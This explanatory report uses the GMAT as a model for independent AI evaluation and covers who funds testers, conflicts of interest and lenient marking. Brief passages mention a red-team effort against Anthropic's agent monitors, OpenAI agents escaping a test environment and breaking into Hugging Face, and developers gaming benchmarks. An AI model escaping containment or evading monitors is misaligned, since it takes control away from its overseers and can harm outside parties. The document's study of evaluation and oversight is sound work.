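# The GMAT as a model for independent testing of AI systems: what transfers and what does not

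## How the GMAT is run, and how it differs from testing AI models

The Graduate Management Admission Test (GMAT) is a standardised exam for people applying to business school, typically for a Master of Business Administration (MBA). The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), a nonprofit association of business schools, owns it. More than 7,700 programmes at over 2,400 schools accept the result, according to *GMAC To Launch A Tool That Lets Applicants Submit Their Best GMAT* (Ethier, 2026). Applicants pay most of the cost. GMAC marks the exam and sends the score directly to the school, so no school can raise it beforehand.

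AI companies have no such examiner between them and their customers. Buyers and governments rely on a mixture of the companies' own test results and outside tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that when outside tests draw on non-public information, developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. This raises the question of whether an outside body could test AI models the way GMAC tests applicants, and keep the results out of the developer's control.

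The GMAT scores people, though it is often mistaken for a ranking of business schools. Magazines rank the schools, partly on average GMAT scores that the schools report. GMAC, which owns the test, is also less independent of the schools than the comparison suggests, since schools founded it and school staff hold most of the seats on its board.

### Who runs GMAC

In the early 1950s demand for graduate business degrees was growing, and American schools wanted a fairer and more consistent way to admit students. GMAC's *The GMAT Exam Turns 60* (2014) lists the nine schools that met with Educational Testing Service (ETS), a testing organisation, in 1953: Columbia, Harvard, Northwestern, Rutgers, Seton Hall, Chicago, Michigan, Pennsylvania, and Washington University in St. Louis. The first 1,291 candidates sat the new exam on 6 February 1954. The schools wanted scores that would predict how students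 did in their courses, and a 1957 study examined whether they did.

The exam is older than the association that owns it. According to GMAC's timeline, the schools set up a corporation separate from ETS in 1970, with 30 members, and it hired its first employees in 1982. GMAC ended its long-term contract with ETS in 2005, and from 2006 it worked with Pearson VUE and ACT to provide the exam in test centres. GMAC could change contractors and keep the test because owning a test and administering it are separate jobs.

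GMAC had 227 member schools in 34 countries, according to a 2023 governance sheet. That is under a tenth of the schools that accept the exam, so most institutions relying on GMAT scores have no vote in how GMAC runs. The board has sole discretion over membership. Membership is free, but under the policy the board adopted in November 2025, members "are expected to use, and ideally prefer" the GMAT or another GMAC test. Each year a member must also vote in the board elections, supply data for a survey of applications, attend a conference and show "engagement" with GMAC, one sign of which is the volume of scores sent to the school. In return, members get benefits such as up to 15 exam fee waivers a year and the chance to nominate people for the board.

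This arrangement is unusual for an examining body. Member schools bring GMAC business, because applicants take the exam that schools ask for and their fees keep GMAC going. *Graduate Management Admission Council™*, an entry on the website of the accrediting body AACSB, describes the council as working "on behalf of the schools", which seems about right.

The board has between 15 and 19 directors, and GMAC's *Board Nominations* sets out where they come from:

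- six to eight are deans of member schools, and the members' deans elect them;
- four to six are other representatives of member schools, such as heads of admissions, and their fellow representatives elect them;
- four to six are current or former executives of other organisations, and the sitting board elects them;
- the last is GMAC's chief executive, who has a vote.

Schools therefore always hold a majority, with at least ten seats against at most seven for the outside executives and the chief executive combined. The directors who joined in July 2026 are the dean of Cornell's business school and senior admissions or enrolment officials from Southern Methodist University and Columbia (GMAC, 2026). The two co-chairs are a serving dean at the University of Cape Town and a former partner at the consulting firm EY.

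Directors owe their loyalty to GMAC and not to the school that employs them, but competition among the member schools is probably the better protection. If a dean wanted an easier exam to make her own applicants look better, it would make her rivals' applicants look better too. Competition is a much weaker protection against something all the schools want, such as more applicants.

### One score, three layers

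GMAC usually releases a GMAT score within three business days but allows itself up to twenty, and specially trained auditors review any exam that its data analysis flags. The applicant sees her score before any school does and then, as GMAC's *How to Send Your Score* explains, decides whether to send it and to which programmes. If she has taken the exam twice, she chooses which score to send. If she sends nothing, GMAC's privacy policy bars it from telling a school anything about her appointment. She cannot supply the score herself, because GMAC treats it as official only if it is sent through GMAC's website, not as a screenshot, PDF or printout.

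GMAC's *GMAT™ Score Report Terms of Use* (2026) make GMAC the sole owner of the score data and give schools a licence to use it. A school may use the data only to evaluate applicants for admission or financial aid, and may not modify, publish or pass it on without GMAC's written consent.

Only GMAC can change an individual score. According to its *Fairness First* (2025), GMAC can cancel a score before release, which is when over 90% of cancellations happen, or revoke it afterwards if new evidence turns up. The applicant has seven days to appeal, and schools receive official notice once the decision is final. *Fairness First* also acknowledges that some cheats leave no evidence and are not caught.

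GMAC can also change what a score report contains. In June 2026 GMAC (2026) announced the Superscore, which combines a candidate's best section scores from different sittings into a new total, and scheduled it for August. Candidates still choose one sitting to send, with the Superscore beside it, and schools decide which figure to weigh. GMAC said it was responding to "score anxiety", which leads good candidates to withhold scores or apply to fewer schools. Studies of undergraduate admissions have also found superscores to be the better predictors. GMAC says its staff have found evidence that this holds at graduate level, though it still plans validity studies with the schools. Ethier quotes a test-preparation teacher who had learned that some schools were already calculating superscores. None of this is improper, but the Superscore can never be lower than the candidate's best single sitting,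 and every member school benefits if nervous applicants apply. A testing body (an organisation that owns a test, runs it and keeps the scores) can be safe from any one interested party and still drift in a direction that suits all of them.

When the applicant enrols, her 655 goes into the average for her class. The school calculates that average, and it can change the result honestly by admitting people with higher scores or by excusing people from the exam. Poets&Quants (2025) reported that 28% of an entering class at Indiana University's Kelley School of Business had GMAT scores, 17% had scores from a rival exam, the GRE, and 55% had applied with test waivers. The GMAT average for that class therefore describes little more than a quarter of its students.

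Waivers could raise the average GMAT score a school reports. In a hypothetical class of forty, thirty students average 690 and ten average 610, so the school reports 670. If it had waived the exam for those ten before they sat it, it would report 690 for the same class. A school can also report a false average, as some have done. A magazine would need GMAC's consent to check an average against the underlying score reports, because the terms that protect individual scores also stop the school from showing them to anyone else.

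The last layer is the ranking, for which each publication sets its own weights, as GMAC tells applicants in a guide. *Fortune* ranks 72 programmes entirely on figures that the schools submit in a survey, and average GMAT score counts for 10% of the total, according to Suarez's *Methodology for Fortune’s 2026 Ranking of the Best MBA Programs* (2023, updated February 2026). *U.S. News* also surveys the schools. It gives 25% to selectivity, which covers median test scores, undergraduate grades and acceptance rate, as Clear Admit's *U.S. News 2026 Best Business Schools* (2026) reports. The magazine can reorder the schools by changing a weight, even if no applicant's score has changed.

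When a school leaves out a figure, *Fortune* fills in the median for that category. Read literally, this rule means that a school whose GMAT average is below the median would be better off not reporting it.

The GMAT's protections make it hard for a school to tamper with an individual score, but they don't extend to rankings that use GMAT averages. A school's place in those rankings depends on its honesty, its admissions choices and an editor's formula.

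### Who plays which part in AI

The models at issue come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Brundage and colleagues include companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They also include any company that significantly extends the capabilities of an existing frontier model, even if it did not train that model from scratch. They use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation operating it. Some evaluations are exams with questions and marks, while others are closer to inspections.

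A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model but neither built it nor belongs to its developer. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do on a computer and studies whether their developers might lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and has accepted no funding from AI companies, though they provide it with large amounts of free model usage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was founded in November 2023. By the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had evaluated more than 30 models and had shared the results mostly with government and the companies. It has since published more of its results. In 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish. A third organisation, Redwood Research, worked alongside METR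 in the summer of 2026.

Evaluators often want privileged access, which is any access to a model or its records beyond what an ordinary customer gets. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, METR (2026) received the final version, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning it writes out before answering. METR used an API for all of this, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account.

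METR got more access than many evaluators do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get days rather than weeks to test a model, and little technical information about it. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

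In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, the model took the test, as the applicant who scored 655 did. But OpenAI trained the model, chose which snapshots (fixed versions of the model, each from a given day) METR would see, provided METR's access to them and approved the write-up. OpenAI's reputation also depended on the findings.

| Part | GMAT | AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the test | Applicant | Model |
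| Makes the test-taker what it is | Nobody involved in the test | Developer |
| Decides when to test and what to submit | Applicant | Developer |
| Owns and marks the test | GMAC | Third-party evaluator, or the developer itself |
| Relies on the result | Admissions offices | Buyers, regulators and the developer |
| Gains or loses standing | Business school | Developer |

The most important power that AI developers have and business schools lack is probably the ability to make the test-taker. A business school that wants a higher average score has to recruit people who already score well, in competition with other schools. A developer that wants a higher score can change the model, and can tailor the change to the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that teams may train on the test questions, submit as often as they like or report only the flattering results,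 often without breaking any current norm.

Their proposal would treat AI testing as a proctored exam, explicitly modeled on the SAT, the GRE and the bar exams. Questions would stay secret until the test began, and every model would run in an identical sealed environment that logged all inputs and outputs. This would work well against models being tested on questions they had already seen, but more is needed to verify identity. GMAC can check a test taker's passport and fingerprint or face, and that same person will later turn up for class. With a model, someone also has to confirm that the snapshot being tested is the version customers will use, and the developer can replace that version the following week.

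The GMAT's rules on selective reporting are a poor model for AI testing. A GMAT candidate may see her score and then withhold it. This does limited harm because each sitting takes time and money. The most determined candidate that Ethier's test-preparation teacher could recall had sat the exam nine times. A developer can produce many snapshots of a model and test each privately before choosing one to submit, so it would benefit far more from being allowed to withhold scores.

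The schools that govern GMAC have to teach whoever they admit, so they have a practical reason to want scores that predict something, whatever they might wish their averages to be. Frontier developers also have a reason to want accurate results, because they use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release, and missing a danger can lead to an expensive incident. But they also race one another to release, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow a test's scope or sign off early. Buyers and regulators, the outsiders who rely most on the result, have no say in these decisions. An association of AI developers that owned a common test would be structured like GMAC, but its members would be testing their own products.

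Some of what AI evaluators now do has no counterpart in the GMAT. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this an embedded assessment, in which evaluators get access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR and Redwood carried out a second one in July and August. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though they could not query the model involved. The business-school equivalent would be GMAC sending someone to sit in on lectures and read the admissions files. A testing body that copied only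 the GMAT exam could not see how a developer supervises the models it uses inside the company.

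## Evidence that results change with who pays or marks

A GMAT-style testing body for AI would be worth building only if its results differed from those of a tester funded by developers' fees. It would offer payer separation, meaning that the tester's income does not depend on the institutions its results make look good or bad. The best evidence on whether this separation changes results comes from pollution audits, bond ratings and school exams.

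### The incentive to be lenient

A tester that lives on fees has a reason to go easy on any client who could take its business elsewhere. How strong a reason depends on four quantities:

- *s*, the share of the tester's yearly income that the client could withdraw;
- *p*, how much likelier the client is to leave after a harsh result than after a lenient one;
- *q*, the chance that someone discovers the leniency;
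- *L*, the share of yearly income the tester would lose if that happened.

Leniency pays when *s* × *p* is greater than *q* × *L*.

For the GMAT, *s* is tiny. GMAC's testing revenue was $45.4 million in 2024 (Byrne, 2026, *GMAC Posts Massive $6.8 Million Loss On Test Taking*), and a candidate in the United States pays $275 to sit the exam in person, or about 0.0006% of that revenue. Suppose that a low score would certainly drive her away (*p* = 1) and that a scandal over inflated scores would cost GMAC a tenth of its testing revenue. GMAC would then gain by inflating her score only if the chance of exposure were below about 1 in 16,500. The real incentive to inflate is probably weaker, and GMAC may even gain from a low score, because a candidate who dislikes her score can pay to sit the exam again.

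If a tester has five equal clients, each supplies 20% of its income. If a harsh result makes a client 25 percentage points more likely to leave, reporting that result honestly costs the tester 5% of its income on average. If a scandal would again cost 10% of its income, leniency is more profitable when the chance of exposure is below 50%. If exposure would put the tester out of business, leniency is still more profitable when that chance is below 5%. There are few frontier developers, so a testing body that charged them for its work would be much closer to this case than to GMAC's.

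The calculation leaves out bribes. A candidate might pay far more than $275 for a better score, and her small fee doesn't stop an employee from taking the money. The calculation also covers leniency only as a business decision, though a marker may be lenient because they feel sorry for someone.

Still, the inequality shows what a reformer could change. Spreading the cost over many payers, or paying testers from a common fund, reduces *s*. Taking away the client's choice of tester reduces *p*, and rechecking the tester's work raises *q*.

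### When the audited company pays

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed all of these together. Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who took readings in three seasons and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Under the scheme's formal safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

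Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test new audit rules on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned about half the plants to the new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit (about $900), while plants in the comparison group reported paying around 24,000. Staff from independent engineering colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, giving the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per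 audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers sent the same colleges, unannounced, to plants in the comparison group. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, with 73% of all plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Many auditors had probably not taken all the readings, since a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees and plants were paying little more than half of that.

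The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings in the band just under the limit, whereas 14% of readings from the return visits fell there. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. This suggests that the change did not come only from better auditors joining the new scheme. The comparison uses only the auditors' reports, however. When Duflo and colleagues subtracted the return-visit readings to account for real differences in pollution, the difference was in the same direction but less certain (*p* = 0.12).

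The trial cannot isolate the effect of payer separation, because assignment, payment and checking all changed together. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could keep choosing lenient ones even if a central pool paid the fee. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could take the extra money and keep inventing readings. The accuracy bonus is a partial exception, since it started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, though the researchers had not randomised its timing. The trial also lasted only two years, which may be too short for auditors and checkers to start colluding.

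A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until July 1974, the rating agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who used its ratings. It then began charging the issuers, the companies whose bonds it rated. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While investors were still paying S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have affected both agencies' ratings. In an earlier summary of the work, which covers bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, Jiang, Stanford and Xie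 (2011) put the average rise in S&P's ratings at about 20% of a rating category. The rise reduced the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. This is roughly what S&P's incentives would predict, since it loses more revenue when a higher-paying client leaves, and a weak borrower has more reason to leave over a harsh rating.

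But nobody assigned the change at random, and agreement with Moody's doesn't show which agency had been right. An issuer that pays for a rating may also hand over more private information, so S&P's ratings may have risen because S&P knew more. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, a 2014 article on the same two switches, reports that the agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default once issuers paid them. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits.

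The 2014 article tests accuracy better because it compares ratings with what later happened to the companies, whereas Jiang and colleagues compare them with another agency's ratings. Better information could perhaps explain the rise in ratings for weak borrowers, whose private accounts might matter most, but it is a less natural explanation for a rise among the bonds that brought in the largest fees. Better information and the incentive to win fees could both have raised ratings. The finding that ratings changed when the payer changed seems secure, but whether they got worse remains open. An AI evaluator could face the same trade-off, since a developer that might pay for a test also controls the access needed to run it.

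Having investors pay for ratings, instead of issuers, may also bias them. Columbia Law School's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that these ratings lean towards what the paying investors want, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, by Qin and Zhou, compares three agencies that issuers pay with one, Egan-Jones, that investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. Neither way of paying was better overall. If the buyers of AI systems paid for testing, their preferences might bias the results too, because a company that has already built its products on a model may not want to learn that the model is unsafe.

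### When no money changes hands

Teachers in New York inflated exam scores for years, even though no fee was at stake. The state's high-school students must pass the Regents Examinations to graduate. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the most important pass mark is 65. Until 2012, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams, including the essays.

*The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.6 million of these exams, which about 515,000 New York City students took between the school years 2003–04 and 2009–10. Dee and colleagues estimated how many students should have received each score by fitting a smooth curve to the distribution, leaving out scores near the pass marks. Far fewer students than estimated scored just below a pass mark, and far more scored at or just above it. From the size of this gap, they estimated that teachers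 had raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all the exams. Andrews (2016) reports that students who took the history exam were 14 times as likely to score 65 as 64.

The marking rules made this easier. Teachers had to mark maths and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. The rule was meant to improve accuracy, but it gave teachers another look at the students who had narrowly failed. If teachers had only been correcting mistakes, they would also have found students who had passed by mistake, and the surplus of scores would not have been so concentrated at the pass mark. The state centrally marked the city's maths and English tests for younger students, and those scores show no such jump.

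In May 2011, after newspapers exposed the pattern, the state banned the second marking. The city tried central marking in 2012, with teachers grading exams from other schools, and extended it to every high school by June 2013. The table gives Dee and colleagues' estimates of the share of narrowly failing scores that teachers raised to a pass, counting only the pass mark of 65.

| | June 2010: local marking, second marking allowed | June 2011: second marking banned | June 2012: pilot schools marked centrally |
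|---|---|---|---|
| Schools in the 2012 pilot | 73.2% | 17.2% | 0.4% |
| Other schools | 62.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |

The 0.4% is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by June 2013 the inflation had disappeared in both groups. The June 2012 comparison is the most useful because every school was under the ban by then, but only those that still marked their own students' work continued to inflate scores. The markers in the pilot were teachers too, so the difference was whose students they were marking.

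The ban came before central marking, so Dee and colleagues cannot tell whether central marking would have been enough without it. The pilot schools also joined largely through existing networks rather than by random selection, though their exam results before the reforms were similar to those of the other schools.

Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers inflated scores mostly to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. The evidence is against the more obvious explanation, pressure on schools to produce good results. Teachers raised about 60% of narrowly failing scores in 2001 and 2002, before the federal and city systems that judged schools by their results began, and 42% from 2008 to 2010, when both systems were running. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated scores about as often as schools that had met them. In an experiment that offered some schools bonuses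 for good results, those schools inflated slightly fewer scores (41%) than the others (44%).

A student whose score a teacher had raised was about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma. Dee and colleagues think some students moved on without having learned the basics.

This suggests that payer separation alone is not enough to prevent lenient marking. These teachers were lenient even though *s* in the inequality above was zero for them, and only a change of marker stopped it completely. An AI evaluator with no financial tie to a developer could still come to sympathise with its staff, particularly after working beside them. The amount of judgement in the marking probably matters too. Teachers inflated scores somewhat less in maths and science than in English and history, which rely more on essays,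 though a chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions still showed a smaller version of the same jump.

### Whether reputation keeps paid testers honest

*An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness of issuer-paid vs. investor-paid ratings* sets out the rating agencies' standard reply, which is that their business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee could be worth risking it. In terms of the calculation, they are claiming that *L* is so large that leniency is never profitable.

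This is plausible for a large agency with thousands of clients, and the 2014 findings on default support it. The findings of Jiang and colleagues count against it, because S&P also had a reputation to protect in 1974, yet its ratings rose where the fees were larger.

Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but did not default less often. The advantage was greater for companies with more reason to put pressure on the agency or to manipulate the information they gave it. The better ratings persisted even though investors had adjusted for them. Investors paid less for these companies' bonds than the ratings would suggest, and bond prices followed the ratings less closely as the relationship grew longer.

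The Gujarat audits allow a more direct test, because researchers could measure each auditor's accuracy. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), examined 17 audit firms that plants in the comparison group had hired themselves. Fifteen firms reported less pollution on average than the return visits found, seven of them by a statistically significant margin. The possibility of losing their licences had not kept these firms honest. Plants chose their own auditors, and most plants were attracted to auditors with a reputation for leniency.

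A few accurate auditors survived, however, and they may even have earned more. Audit fees were 12% higher for auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy than for those at the 25th, though with only 17 firms this difference could easily be chance. Plants that hired the more accurate auditors also received about 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner plants hired strict auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide.

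An auditor's reputation therefore mattered somewhat in Gujarat, mainly to plants with good results to report. A developer confident in its model might hire a strict evaluator for the same reason. Developers with something to hide, whose models outsiders most need to know about, would choose a different evaluator.

A reputation can suffer only if somebody finds the error and acts on it. Anyone who plotted the Regents scores could see the inflation, and a state education official admitted in 2011 that the anomalies had been known about for some time. But the state changed the rules only after the newspapers had published their analyses. In Gujarat, it took a second measurement at the same plant to reveal the errors. With bonds, a default eventually shows that a rating was too generous, though one default proves little. Errors in AI testing may be harder to detect than any of these. If an evaluator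 passes a dangerous model and nothing goes wrong for a year, its reputation is undamaged, and the next client can't tell whether the testing was good or the evaluator was lucky.

Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation should work better where there are only a few large testers, because each has more to lose, but say recent American experience suggests that even a very concentrated market needs a regulator. On this evidence, reputation seems useful alongside independent rechecking but unlikely to replace it well.

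### The limits of GMAC's own separation

GMAC is well protected against pressure from any single candidate, but candidates are not its only source of income. Its tax filings, published by the news organisation ProPublica, show $56.4 million in revenue from programme services in 2024. Subtracting Byrne's figure for testing leaves about $11 million, or a fifth, from other sources. The website TOEFL Resources says GMAC's programme revenue comes from the GMAT, a second exam called the NMAT, and "other services" for schools and test takers, so some of the money comes directly from schools. The filings also list an executive in charge of student recruitment services in 2020, and another in charge of "school and industry engagement" in 2024.

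GMAC used to depend less on income other than test fees. In 2012 it collected $87.7 million in test fees out of $92.7 million in programme revenue (Byrne, 2014, *60 Years Later*), which left about $5 million from everything else. That other income has roughly doubled since then, while test fees have fallen by almost half.

GMAC's larger dependence on schools is indirect, since it loses applicants' fees when a school stops asking for the GMAT. A single school has little power over GMAC. If the 2,400 or so schools that accept the exam each accounted for an equal share of testing revenue, losing one would cost GMAC about $19,000 a year. The most popular schools bring in much more, but probably not enough to make falsifying scores for any of them worthwhile.

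Schools put more pressure on GMAC when many of them act in the same direction. GMAC administered 161,377 exams in the year to June 2021 and 93,196 in the year to June 2025. Byrne attributes the decline to competition from a rival exam and to programmes that no longer require a test. According to ProPublica, GMAC ran a deficit in five of the six years from 2019 to 2024, including one of $6.8 million in 2024. Its main customers, which also control its board, are slowly leaving. This gives GMAC little reason to alter anybody's score, but it adds to the pressure to suit schools in general. That pressure may already have shaped the Superscore.

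GMAC can resist some of this pressure because it has savings. At the end of 2024 it had net assets of $164.3 million, mostly in cash and publicly traded securities. That was more than twice what it spent that year, and would cover losses at the 2024 rate for over twenty years. The calculation at the start of this section leaves out savings, which matter a great deal to a tester deciding whether it can afford to lose a client. GMAC built at least part of its reserve when the exam was highly profitable and schools had fewer alternatives. A new AI testing body would start without a reserve unless someone funded one.

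## Choosing who funds and governs an AI testing body

GMAC can displease any one applicant at little financial risk because so many others pay to take the GMAT. At $275 a sitting, raising $50 million would take about 182,000 fees. A testing body for frontier AI might have to raise that sum from five developers, at $10 million each, so it would depend heavily on every one of them. Charging separately for every model snapshot would not reduce that dependence, because the same five developers would pay all the fees.

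The GMAT can also charge applicants, who want the score, rather than schools, whose standing depends on it. In AI testing the developer is in both positions, so either developers pay under an arrangement that reduces their influence over the tester, or somebody else pays.

### Fees from the developer being tested

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to hire the evaluator. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, sometimes works this way. According to its published principles, it asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, does other assessments without payment, and states in its public reports which were paid for. The leaderboard company Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by users' votes and also sells evaluations to developers. Fees are quick to arrange and grow with the amount of testing, but they carry the risk described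 in the earlier calculation, that a client supplying a large share of the tester's income can leave.

Evaluators have tried to make fees safer by attaching conditions. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that the nonprofit lab Transluce founded and chairs, published a standard called AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Under AEF-1, the developer must have no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

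SecureBio explains more specifically how it meets the standard. It says it never accepts funding that depends on the results, chooses its own methods, and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see the reports in advance and can point out confidential business information. Epoch AI, a research institute, considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a funded partnership. Control over the reports doesn't determine who may see the test questions, however, which became an issue when OpenAI paid for Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath.

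These conditions stop a developer from buying a particular result, but they do little about the evaluator's need for repeat business. If SecureBio publishes a damning report, the developer still owes the agreed fee, but it can hire someone else next time. In the earlier inequality, a ban on contingent pay changes neither *s* (the share of income the client could withdraw) nor *p* (how much likelier the client is to leave after a harsh result). Charging only for costs helps a little, since an evaluator that makes no profit on a job loses less if the client leaves, but it still needs income to pay its staff.

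The AI Evaluator Forum seems to have recognised this. Its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), which more than 100 people signed, goes further than AEF-1 on funding. It asks for funding mechanisms that would give evaluators confidence that they will stay funded after unflattering findings, but it doesn't specify one.

They also want evaluators placed inside a frontier developer to have no other significant commercial business with it, which may be hard to arrange. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators, and Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's models. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, offers a product called Watcher. Selling products to ordinary companies could make an evaluator less dependent on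 developers, but selling them to developers would make it more dependent. Evaluators need money from somewhere, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several narrower gaps in AEF-1. Evaluators must state whether any of their staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but the question doesn't cover staff who left one of those companies last month or have a job offer pending from one. One person working on METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No". Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own public list of disclosures, but a less scrupulous organization could have filled in the same checklist without disclosing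 them. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

Another gap is that a competitor is allowed to control the evaluator, as long as the evaluator discloses any equity the competitor holds. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, though Bak-Coleman found no public statement on whether Anthropic has any control over it. With so few developers in the industry, a rival's influence over a tester could matter as much as the client's, and it would push the tester towards harsher assessments.

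Adding a few items to the checklist would close most of these gaps. The problem of repeat business is harder to solve because that would require a different way of paying.

### A common fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would then choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimates this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, or $50 million to $250 million from five companies. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set standards for who could be an assessor, and rotate assessors who had worked with one company for a set period. The AI Safety Fund, a research fund linked to the developers' association, the Frontier Model Forum, is a partial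 precedent. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, initially ran it.

The fund would protect individual assessors well because a developer that disliked a finding could not drop the assessor, and the assessor's next job would come from the fund. The Gujarat trial used a similar arrangement, in which a central pool paid auditors whom the plants had not chosen.

But the fund would still depend on the developers. Koivula and Tlaie ask companies for a commitment and do not propose a legal duty to pay, so a developer could punish the whole system by leaving it. Capital spending is also an awkward base for contributions, because a developer that rents its computers from a cloud provider has much less of it than one that builds its own data centres, even if both train equally capable models.

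The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) adds the US government to a similar design. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors and assign them to audits, and an industry fee would pay for the work. But the fee would be opt-in, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out unless opting in gave them something they badly wanted.

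### A compulsory levy

Companies cannot opt out of a levy. American accounting has had one since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set up a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. These public companies had to fund the board in proportion to their market value, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, had to approve its budget.

Suppose an AI testing body needs $50 million a year, and five developers with combined annual revenue of $100 billion share the cost in proportion to revenue. Each would pay 0.05% of its revenue.

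| Developer | Revenue | Payment | Testing budget if this developer withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $20 million | $30 million |
| B | $30 billion | $15 million | $35 million |
| C | $15 billion | $7.5 million | $42.5 million |
| D | $10 billion | $5 million | $45 million |
| E | $5 billion | $2.5 million | $47.5 million |

If the payments are voluntary, A supplies 40% of the body's income. Suppose again that a harsh result makes a payer 25 percentage points more likely to leave. An honest but harsh report on A then costs the body 10% of its income on average, twice as much as with five equal clients. If a scandal over leniency would also cost 10%, the body loses less on average by going easy on A, unless exposure is certain.

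If the payments become compulsory, the developers pay the same amounts, but A can no longer withdraw its $20 million, so *s* is zero.

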